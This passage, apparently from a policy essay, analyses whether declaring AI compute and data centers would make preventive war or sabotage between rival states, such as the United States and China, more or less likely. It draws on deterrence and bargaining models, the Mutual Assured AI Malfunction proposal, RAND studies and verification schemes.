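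Hendrycks and colleagues also want data centers to be more transparent. D could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help it tell a dangerous project from a data center that serves ordinary customers. AI systems might do the inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules. If both sides trusted these systems, using them would ease the transparency-security tradeoff.

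In Coe and Vaynman's account, T keeps inspectors out because inspections would make an attack easier. Under MAIM, T's data centers have to remain easy to attack, and T lets inspectors in to show that D has no reason to attack them. T would accept this arrangement only if it cared more about avoiding mistaken sabotage than about the chance to get ahead.

### Would the threat work?

D has to find a dangerous project and then stop it. Suppose D finds 90 percent of such projects and its sabotage works 80 percent of the time. T then has a 28 percent chance of finishing. With the baseline gain of E = 0.4, this chance is worth 0.112 to T, slightly more than the project's cost of k = 0.1, so T goes ahead. D would have to find almost 94 percent of projects to deter T.

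In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is more optimistic about China's ability to monitor American projects. It argues that China has capable spies and a strong motive to use them, and that American projects probably lack the security to stop them. But many influential people in China doubt that the current approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. China might therefore know what an American project was doing without believing that it was dangerous.

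Even with good intelligence, D would have to decide when to act. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold for an attack. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that an explicit red line makes a threat more believable but also shows a rival how far it can safely go. A vaguer threat might keep the rival further from the point that would trigger an attack.

A red line also has to be measurable. Suppose D threatened to sabotage any system with a time horizon above 24 hours. METR's estimates can be so uncertain that D might be unable to tell whether a model had crossed the line. Inspections might show whether AI was doing all of a project's research, but AI's share of the work is likely to rise gradually, so the result could still be disputed.

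Mazarr also argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection is stronger against a threat to destroy a country's whole AI industry than against a threat to delay a single project. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument requires only delay, which they expect sabotage to achieve. The threat's credibility therefore depends largely on whether a bid for dominance would need a few very large sites or could continue at many smaller ones.

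If T reached superintelligence before D acted, T might be able to block any attack. Mazarr concludes that the threat of attack would not stop T from racing, and it could even give T a reason to hurry. Schram's work suggests the threat could also fail because a T that expects only limited attacks may build more.

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other obsessively for a danger that neither could define. He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which worked because each side could retaliate after an attack. MAIM depends instead on each side being ready to attack first.

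The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. A state may fire vulnerable missiles because it fears losing its means of retaliation, but vulnerable data centers do not create the same pressure to attack unless the state needs them to fight back. Under MAIM, D's main reason to hurry would be the fear that T will soon be too strong to stop.

Mueller points out that threats of retaliation will do little to deter an attacker that expects its sabotage to stay hidden, although attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. Secrecy could also weaken MAIM, because if T mistakes sabotage for a technical failure, it learns nothing about D's determination to stop it. T might also mistake a technical failure for sabotage and retaliate against D.

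### The dispute over strikes on Chinese data centers

The risk of escalation became a public controversy after the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* in August 2026. The report advises American officials to rehearse, in a simulated crisis, when and how they might keep China from building AGI. Its executive summary does not mention military strikes. It stresses that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and that it may be impossible to observe the moment AGI emerges.

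Press coverage concentrated on strikes. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, quotes Stokes's report as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, according to 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), which relays a report in the South China Morning Post. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, replied that attacking data centers over what China might or might not do with them would be extremely reckless.

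Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, wrote that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war and retaliate against targets including the American mainland. 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026) reports that Hu described this as a way to deter an attack, not a wish for war. Neither Stokes nor Hu speaks for a government, but their exchange shows why D cannot assume that c is small for a limited strike. If T responds as Hu recommends, c is the cost of a war between nuclear powers.

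### How likely is an attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios for how pressure to attack could turn into war. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. The published version of their study uses four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes. They correspond closely to parts of the bargaining models:

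| Variable | Closest part of the models |
|---|---|
| The kind of power shift that leaders expect | E, and how quickly and permanently T's strength rises |
| How well different kinds of attack would work | The probability of success, s, and how long an attack stops T |
| What the attacks would cost | c |
| Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable | D's belief that a stronger T would be hostile |

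According to the study, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger grows if they also think change will be rapid and the first state to develop AGI will keep its lead. D must also think it can avoid a wider war. An attack therefore requires several beliefs at once, which helps explain why the overall probability could be low even though the stakes are high.

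Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. In the first case, D already has AGI and T is catching up. One possible reason for the difference, based on the models, is that in the second case T might never get AGI, which lowers D's expected gain from attacking. Suppose that neither state has AGI, D sees a 30 percent chance of T crossing the threshold, an attack would work 60 percent of the time, and stopping T would be worth 0.4 to D. D then expects to gain 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.072 by attacking, well below the cost of 0.2.

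Now suppose D has AGI and has seen what it can do. D thinks T has a 90 percent chance of developing AGI too, and D's new capabilities raise the chance that an attack would succeed to 80 percent. The expected gain is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288, so D attacks. A state that is catching up may therefore have more to fear from revealing its progress than a state that is pulling ahead.

The state that is behind may also have better options than war. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States develop AGI first if it expected to copy the technology and put it to better use. An attack could then backfire by destroying research that China hoped to exploit.

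There is a little evidence that people's beliefs about AGI affect how they would respond to an AGI crisis. RAND ran exercises in which participants advised the American government during such a crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants who thought the first state to develop AGI would gain an advantage favored a more aggressive response, and thought they had to bypass the government's normal procedures to carry it out. An aggressive response need not mean an attack, and participants in an exercise do not bear the consequences of their advice.

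People often cite the same beliefs as a reason to race to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who expects superintelligence to give the United States a decisive military advantage should also expect its rivals to be willing to fight to prevent this. The two sides may be able to cooperate if both also fear the technology itself. Root (2026) models the race using game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

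### Protecting data centers or reassuring rivals

Mueller describes three ways for T to discourage a preventive attack. T can protect its AI projects so that an attack looks likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure D so that peace looks more attractive.

Each approach has drawbacks. T has to pay for protection in advance, the work may slow its AI research, and an attacker can target whichever weak points remain. Threatening to destroy D's AI projects in return may not deter D if it is losing the race, since it would have less to lose than T. Reassurance is slow because D will notice whatever fits its existing suspicions.

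The approaches can also undermine each other. T cannot make its data centers as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable to prove its good intentions. If T is open about its technology, D may become less suspicious but better able to attack. Mueller finds some measures that largely avoid this conflict, such as backup capacity and a better ability to identify who is behind a covert attack. Both protect T without giving it much new ability to attack D.

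In 2026 RAND researchers proposed strategies that rely on protection far more than MAIM does. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Like Wohlstetter, they want to deter an attack by ensuring that it would fail. Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", adds better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI development.

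Hendrycks and colleagues consider fortification a mistake. They estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would still be vulnerable to hacking and disloyal employees. Even rumors of fortification could convince a rival that T was preparing a bid for dominance. Spreading work among many ordinary sites would avoid some of these problems but make T's projects harder to monitor.

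The earlier example of attacks that may fail shows what separates the two strategies. Suppose D sees every project, with E = 0.4, c = 0.2 and k = 0.1:

| Chance that an attack works | Does D attack if T builds? | Does T build? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | Yes | No | Peace, as MAIM intends |
| 60 percent | Yes | Yes | War |
| 40 percent | No | Yes | Peace, but T becomes stronger |

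Both strategies can keep the peace, but a compromise between them may not. If T improved its defenses enough to lower an attacker's chance of success from 80 to 60 percent, it would make war more likely. T might also have to pass through this range on the way to better protection, and D could attack before T got through it.

Frelinger and Mueller's idea of countering AI-enabled forces could make that transition safer. If D could limit its loss from T's rise to 0.2, it would have no reason to attack even if an attack were certain to work. Both states would therefore benefit if T let D build defenses against T's future weapons.

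Mueller is fairly optimistic overall. States often hate and fear each other, yet wars between them are rare. He sees no clear reason for deterrence to fail more often over AI unless leaders believe AI has made the world much more dangerous. But he assumed that AGI would not appear before the 2030s and would then need more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. Mazarr also expects a gradual transition, and he wrote before METR's evidence that AI progress at Anthropic had accelerated. If the transition comes sooner or faster than they expected, governments will have less time to protect data centers or build trust.

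### Promises not to exploit a lead

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two obstacles. First, a decisive advantage might be worth so much that an aggressive government would accept almost any penalty for breaking its word. Such a government could behave well until it had the advantage and then exploit it. Second, the government's aims might change. If D trusts T's present leaders but sees a 10 percent chance each year that aggressive ones will replace them, it should put the chance of a replacement within four years at 34 percent.

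Public promises are a weak remedy. A leader who breaks one usually risks losing the trust of voters and other governments. But voters might not object if the promise was to a foreign rival and breaking it seemed to benefit the country, and other governments might no longer be able to punish a state that dominated them. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees," which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival. Some would need technology that does not exist yet.

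T can reassure D more easily if D is unsure whether T will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose D will attack if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that T will threaten its survival. If D is sure that T is about to gain the advantage, T has to convince D that the chance of abuse is no more than 20 percent. But suppose D thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60 percent chance that T will get it. D then sees a 36 percent chance that T will gain the advantage, and will keep the peace as long as it thinks T is no more than about 55 percent likely to abuse it. T's promise needs to last only until D catches up or finds another way to protect itself.

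Companies, not the government, are developing most of America's advanced AI, but this may not reassure rivals. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power. They also note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to be less threatening, even when this reduced its ability to win a war. Restraint may therefore serve a leading state's interests. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja disagree, arguing that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them.

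### What the strikes in the Gulf can show

In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran's military and senior leaders. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones (Vogt and Kollars 2026, *Data Center Warfare*). Wu's *Cloud Under Fire* examines reports that drone strikes during the conflict affected infrastructure near Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

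These reports suggest that war can endanger commercial data centers, including those an American company runs abroad. Vogt and Kollars expect very large data centers to become valuable targets. But the strikes are poor evidence that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI development, because Iran was already under attack and retaliating, and AWS data centers serve many ordinary customers.

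Once a war has begun, one more strike adds little to its cost, as with wartime attacks on nuclear facilities. If the strike would cost D only 0.01, any gain above 0.01 makes it worthwhile. By contrast, D has to prevent a loss of more than 0.2 to justify starting a war in the baseline example.

Better evidence would be a peacetime attack on a project that the attacker feared would soon make its rival much stronger. Such attacks might be hard to count, because governments may never reveal covert sabotage. Disclosure carries a separate risk in wartime. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. A declared list of data centers could help the attacker even if neither government had ever considered a preventive war over AI.

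## Which model fits the disclosure of AI compute

Whether a compute declaration makes war more or less likely depends on why D might attack. The five mechanisms disagree about what D does not know and whether a threat could stop T, so they predict different effects:

| Reason for war | What is hidden | Can a threat stop the buildup? | What a strike achieves | What disclosure does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
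| Hidden investment | A secret facility, or secret military work at a known one | Yes, if D would detect it often enough | Stops the project before it makes T stronger | Prevents war if it improves detection enough, and otherwise changes little |
| Visible power shift | Nothing | No | Slows or stops growth that D knows is coming | Little, or makes D more certain of the shift |
| Misperception | How weak T really is | There is less to stop than D thinks | Less than D expects | Removes D's motive, if D believes it |
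| Transparency-security tradeoff | Where T's sites are and how to destroy them | Only if D can both detect the project and attack it | More, once D knows the targets | Improves detection but makes an attack cheaper |
| Reciprocal fear | Whether the rival is about to attack | War can start without a buildup | Protects the attacker's own forces | Calms a false alarm, or exposes forces that a state needs to protect |

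No single row fits compute, because a data center is a visible building, a business, and a possible site for military work. The same declaration can therefore reduce one danger and increase another.

### Secret facilities and secret uses

The hidden-investment model applies to anything that T could choose not to do and D might fail to notice. For example, T could leave a data center out of its declaration, or run a military project inside one it has declared.

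Secret facilities may be the smaller problem. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, report that about 99 percent of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centers that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. These claims support Plan A, a proposed agreement that would let the United States and China check each other's AI projects. Both countries would move almost all their chips to licensed data centers that the other side's auditors could inspect, and other auditors would track new chips from the factories. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States should then be able to account for at least 98.5 percent of China's chips.

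If T hid the other 1.5 percent and expanded it 2.6-fold a year, as fast as the world's total, the hidden capacity would still take more than four years to match T's whole capacity today. Such a small facility matters only if the threshold is already close, or if better algorithms let T cross it with far fewer chips.

Secret use is harder to deal with. In the earlier example, D detected only one in five military projects even when T declared every site, so a declaration barely raises signal quality, ps. Plan A would put monitoring equipment inside the data centers. Its supporters think the technology would take one or two years to develop and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. Monitoring goes far beyond a declaration, but it addresses whether T has started the project that D fears, which is the decisive fact in the hidden-investment model.

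### When compute pays for itself

In Debs and Monteiro's model, D can deter T if (1 − ps)E ≤ k. This assumes that T loses k if D destroys its investment. Weapons programs usually fit this assumption, but companies build data centers to make money. If customers cover the whole cost, k is zero and the condition holds only if D detects every project. If the data center makes a profit, k is negative and even perfect detection would not deter T.

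The predicted risk of war rises quickly as k approaches zero. If D detects half of T's projects and the other numbers match the baseline example, the risk is 67 percent when k is 0.1 and 93 percent when k is 0.02. When k is zero, the risk is 100 percent, because D attacks whether or not it has evidence. Yet the United States and China have both built many commercial data centers, and neither has gone to war to stop the other. Either they think the shift in power is still smaller than the cost of war, or the model is missing something important.

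The model leaves out the revenue that a strike would destroy. Suppose a data center costs 0.1 to build and would earn 0.15 from customers, so that k is −0.05. If D destroys it before it opens, T earns nothing and loses the full 0.1. D can still deter T, but it has to detect 82 percent of such sites, compared with 75 percent in the baseline example, where the program earns no revenue.

This reply depends on how soon D attacks. If T has collected a third of the revenue by then, D needs to detect 90 percent of sites to deter T. Once T has collected two thirds, it has recovered its costs, and no detection rate below 100 percent will deter it. Large data centers are slow to build, so D has time to attack before any revenue arrives, but it would have to attack a site that nobody had yet used for anything dangerous.

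Revenue makes deterrence easier when D fears what T might do with an existing data center. If a military project there costs T only 0.02 in lost sales, D has to detect 95 percent of such projects, as before. If a strike would also destroy 0.15 of future revenue, D has to detect only 69 percent. But T could move the project to a smaller site, where only a tenth of that revenue would be at risk, and D would then have to detect 92 percent.

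Profitable data centers also give an innocent T a reason to accept monitoring and show D that it has nothing to hide. Unlike T in Debs and Monteiro's game, it would lose income if D attacked by mistake. The hidden-investment model therefore still applies despite the objection, but it fits covert military use of commercial data centers better than it fits their construction.

### A buildup that no threat will stop

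Commercial construction is closer to the visible-shift model. D can see large data centers going up, and T's companies will keep building them unless they expect an attack. D would struggle to make a threat to attack over ordinary cloud services believable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

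If no believable threat can stop the buildup, the buildup works like economic growth in Fearon's model. T will be stronger later and cannot credibly promise not to use its strength. A declaration adds little because D already knows that T is growing, although it may correct D's estimate of how fast. T could do more to reassure D by building more slowly or sharing some of the capacity, and declarations would then help D check that T was doing so.

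D has good reason to tolerate T's buildup as long as the extra compute brings T mainly commercial gains. But the same buildup might later take T past a capability threshold without T making any further choice that D could deter.

### Exaggerated estimates of a rival

D may also overestimate how much compute T has, or how much T is spending to get it. People who sell AI to governments can benefit from such overestimates. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then at Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI received a $249 million deal from the Department of Defense in 2022. Whether or not Wang's figure was right, verified declarations would let legislators test claims about a rival's buildup.

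But they would correct only some mistakes. Satellite images already give a fair idea of the size of large data centers, so the largest errors are probably about what T's systems can do, and a chip count reveals little about that.

Governments may also worry too little. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. This could lead them to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI, but it may also make preventive war less likely. Disclosure that ended this complacency might make governments more careful with AI and more willing to fight over it.

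In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Oscar Delaney argues that war would probably be less likely if countries knew more about each other's frontier AI capabilities, because they could more easily agree on their relative strength and settle their disputes. But a country could also become more worried by what it learned, and Delaney calls for more research on this danger.

The "probably" is a judgment, not a measured result. The case for declaring compute is weaker than the case for transparency in general because, as Delaney notes, outsiders struggle to see algorithms and capabilities, not data centers. Delaney also puts the chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50 percent. Delaney therefore expects credible promises not to misuse superintelligence to do more than anything else to prevent a war. AI that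 detected lies might show whether leaders meant to keep a treaty, but not whether their successors would keep it.

### Targets and first strikes

The transparency-security tradeoff matters only if an attacker learns something new from a declaration. D can find the largest data centers without T's help, so T risks little by listing them. Small sites, backup capacity and the work done at each location are more sensitive. T could reduce the risk by declaring national totals and naming only the sites that D can already see, but D would then have trouble checking the rest.

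Katzke and Futerman suggest that countries keep the clusters that train superintelligence in a different place from the compute their armed forces use, so that inspectors could visit the training clusters without learning much about military systems. They also think states would accept more exposure than usual because a treaty on superintelligence would be so valuable. The separation protects military secrets, but it also makes the training clusters an easier target, since D could destroy them without hitting T's armed forces. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would consider this an advantage, while those who want to protect AI projects from attack would not.

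Reciprocal fear requires more than vulnerable data centers, because a data center is not a retaliatory weapon. T would suffer if D destroyed its data centers, but if D planned to use bombers or saboteurs, T could not prevent the attack by destroying D's data centers first.

Striking first would make more sense if D's attack depended on compute, as a large AI-run cyberattack might, or if T needed AI to command its nuclear forces or find their targets. Each state could then protect its own compute or forces by attacking first. A declaration that revealed where these systems ran would make both states quicker to attack, as knowledge of missile sites did in the cutoff example.

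A country can also be tempted to sabotage another without fearing an attack. In Root's simplest model, both countries' economies grow most if they cooperate, but sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does. Proof that T was peaceful would not remove D's incentive here, because D would still gain by sabotaging it.

### What formal models of AI races add

In most formal models of AI races, disclosure does not change what the players know. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) analyzes when self-interest might lead two countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, but leaves their uncertainty about who is ahead to future work.

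In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that both countries know all the payoffs. Their model leaves out attacks but includes the money that countries earn from AI before either develops AGI. Suppose coming first is worth 1 more than coming second, and a country can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent by accelerating while its rival does not. Accelerating is then worth 0.2. If it also creates a risk that lowers each country's expected payoff by 0.25, neither should want to accelerate.

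But if AGI has only a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, an extra 0.01 of revenue per round is enough to make accelerating worthwhile. Commercial returns can therefore start a race that both countries would otherwise have avoided. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to verify each other's restraint, but they do not model how good the verification would have to be.

Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model the timing of information directly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than this maximum. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or keep pace with safety research.

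In one version, each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, because companies develop new models internally before deploying them. If safety research advances at 60 percent of the maximum speed and the delay is six months, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth 2.4 months of full-speed development before its rival can respond. The firms can sustain a slower pace with any delay if the risk of disaster is high, and with none if it is low. At intermediate risk, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough.

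Development has no direct cost in this model, so the result is useful for thinking about compute that pays for itself. The firms hold back because they fear disaster and their rival's response, not because they expect a military strike. Disclosure can therefore support restraint even when k is zero. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR report on internal progress before deployment. A declaration of chips would not replace these reports, because it would not show how capable the internal models were.

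Faster disclosure can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that cannot restart once they stop. Each learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped, and neither is sure that its rival is rational enough to ever stop. When trust is low, both race until a disaster occurs. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make restraint harder, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Very fast detection makes stopping early stable again. This resembles the pattern in Debs and Monteiro's model, where T invests more often as detection improves, until detection is good enough to deter T from investing.

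Fudenberg and Koh think their models might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But neither model lets one player attack the other, so the models are better evidence about whether disclosure could support a slowdown than about whether it would prevent a war.

### Far below a threshold

When T is far from any capability threshold, D assigns a low probability, h, to T crossing one in the next period. Suppose a declaration raises h from 5 to 15 percent. This is well below the baseline cutoff of 50 percent, so D does not attack. The same declaration could lead to war only if D held extreme beliefs, such as in the earlier example where D expected T's advantage to last forever and the cutoff fell to 10 percent.

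At this stage, T's growth is mostly commercial and D has little reason to fight over it. Declarations can correct exaggerated estimates without much danger, as long as they do not reveal sensitive targets. This is also the best time to set up monitoring of how T uses its compute. If the monitoring equipment took two years to develop and T's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, T would have almost seven times as much compute when the equipment was ready. But governments may see little need for monitoring while they still regard superintelligence as science fiction.

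### Near a threshold that nobody can locate

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody is sure what the technology can do and governments are more likely to miscalculate. She therefore thinks faster development could make relations more stable. A shorter period of doubt would give D fewer occasions to consider an attack but would also leave less time to build the monitoring that could reduce the doubt.

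Several mechanisms operate at once near the threshold. A commercial buildup that D used to tolerate might now carry T across, and so might a fairly small secret project. A count of chips can raise h above the cutoff without showing where the threshold is or whether T is trying to cross it. Evidence about what T is doing with its chips would be more useful, if it reached D in time.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the stability of a threat of sabotage depends on whether states can see and sabotage each other's progress, and on how long a dangerous project would take to complete once started. Suppose T would need 60 days to complete such a project, and D would need 30 days to confirm a suspicious report and 20 more to carry out the sabotage. D would then need a report at least every 10 days. Annual or quarterly declarations would be too infrequent, even if perfectly accurate.

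The same work points out that weak security at AI projects could help states watch each other. But it would also make finished systems easier to steal, and a theft might bring a different state across the threshold.

### After one state has crossed

Once T has crossed the threshold and can use its new strength, D can no longer prevent the shift, but secrecy can cause a different kind of war. In the baseline example, T's war payoff has risen to 0.8, so if war still wastes 0.2, D would get nothing by fighting. If D can't tell whether T has crossed, it can offer T 0.8 and keep 0.2, or offer 0.3, which leaves D with 0.7 if T has not crossed but leads to war if T has.

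If D sees a 50 percent chance that T has crossed, the low offer is worth 0.35 to D on average, so D makes it. D would do the same unless it thought the chance was above 71 percent. If T has crossed, it refuses the offer and fights. T could avoid this war by proving how strong it is, although the same proof might have provoked an attack if T had given it just before crossing. T would have to demonstrate what its AI could do, since a chip count would not be enough, and the demonstration might help D find a way to counter the AI.

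D may still fear how T will use its advantage. Patell and Guest point out that complete information about motives and capabilities prevents war only if missing information is the whole problem. They also explain why making a sacrifice to look peaceful may not reassure a rival. An aggressive T gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack until it can dominate, so it would be willing to make the same sacrifice. If openness requires a sacrifice from T, T's acceptance of it is therefore weak evidence of good intentions.

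One possible remedy is for T to put assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise. The sums would have to be very large. If T could use its advantage to take an extra 0.5 in every period, the gain would be worth 2.5 at a discount factor of 0.8, or half the present value of everything the two states will ever divide.

Compute declarations could help with another remedy, in which T promises to build only AI systems that would refuse to threaten other countries' survival. D would have to verify that the known systems behaved this way and that T had no others. Patell and Guest note that ruling out secret data centers might require tracking large amounts of compute. Declarations and inspections could support that tracking.

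The leading state may also consider attacking to preserve its monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash think is more likely. A rival that had decided to stay below the threshold would then benefit from monitoring that proved its restraint, while a rival just short of the threshold would have good reason to hide its progress.

How dangerous this becomes depends on whether the rival can still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first state to build AGI gains complete dominance and the second is left with almost nothing. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is harder to justify when war would be more destructive. In this model of the AGI race, however, waiting does not lower the risk of catastrophe, because the rival may cause one anyway, so both states have reason to hurry. But if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, the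 second state can still inflict terrible losses, and neither state has much to gain from attacking the other, whatever their declarations reveal.
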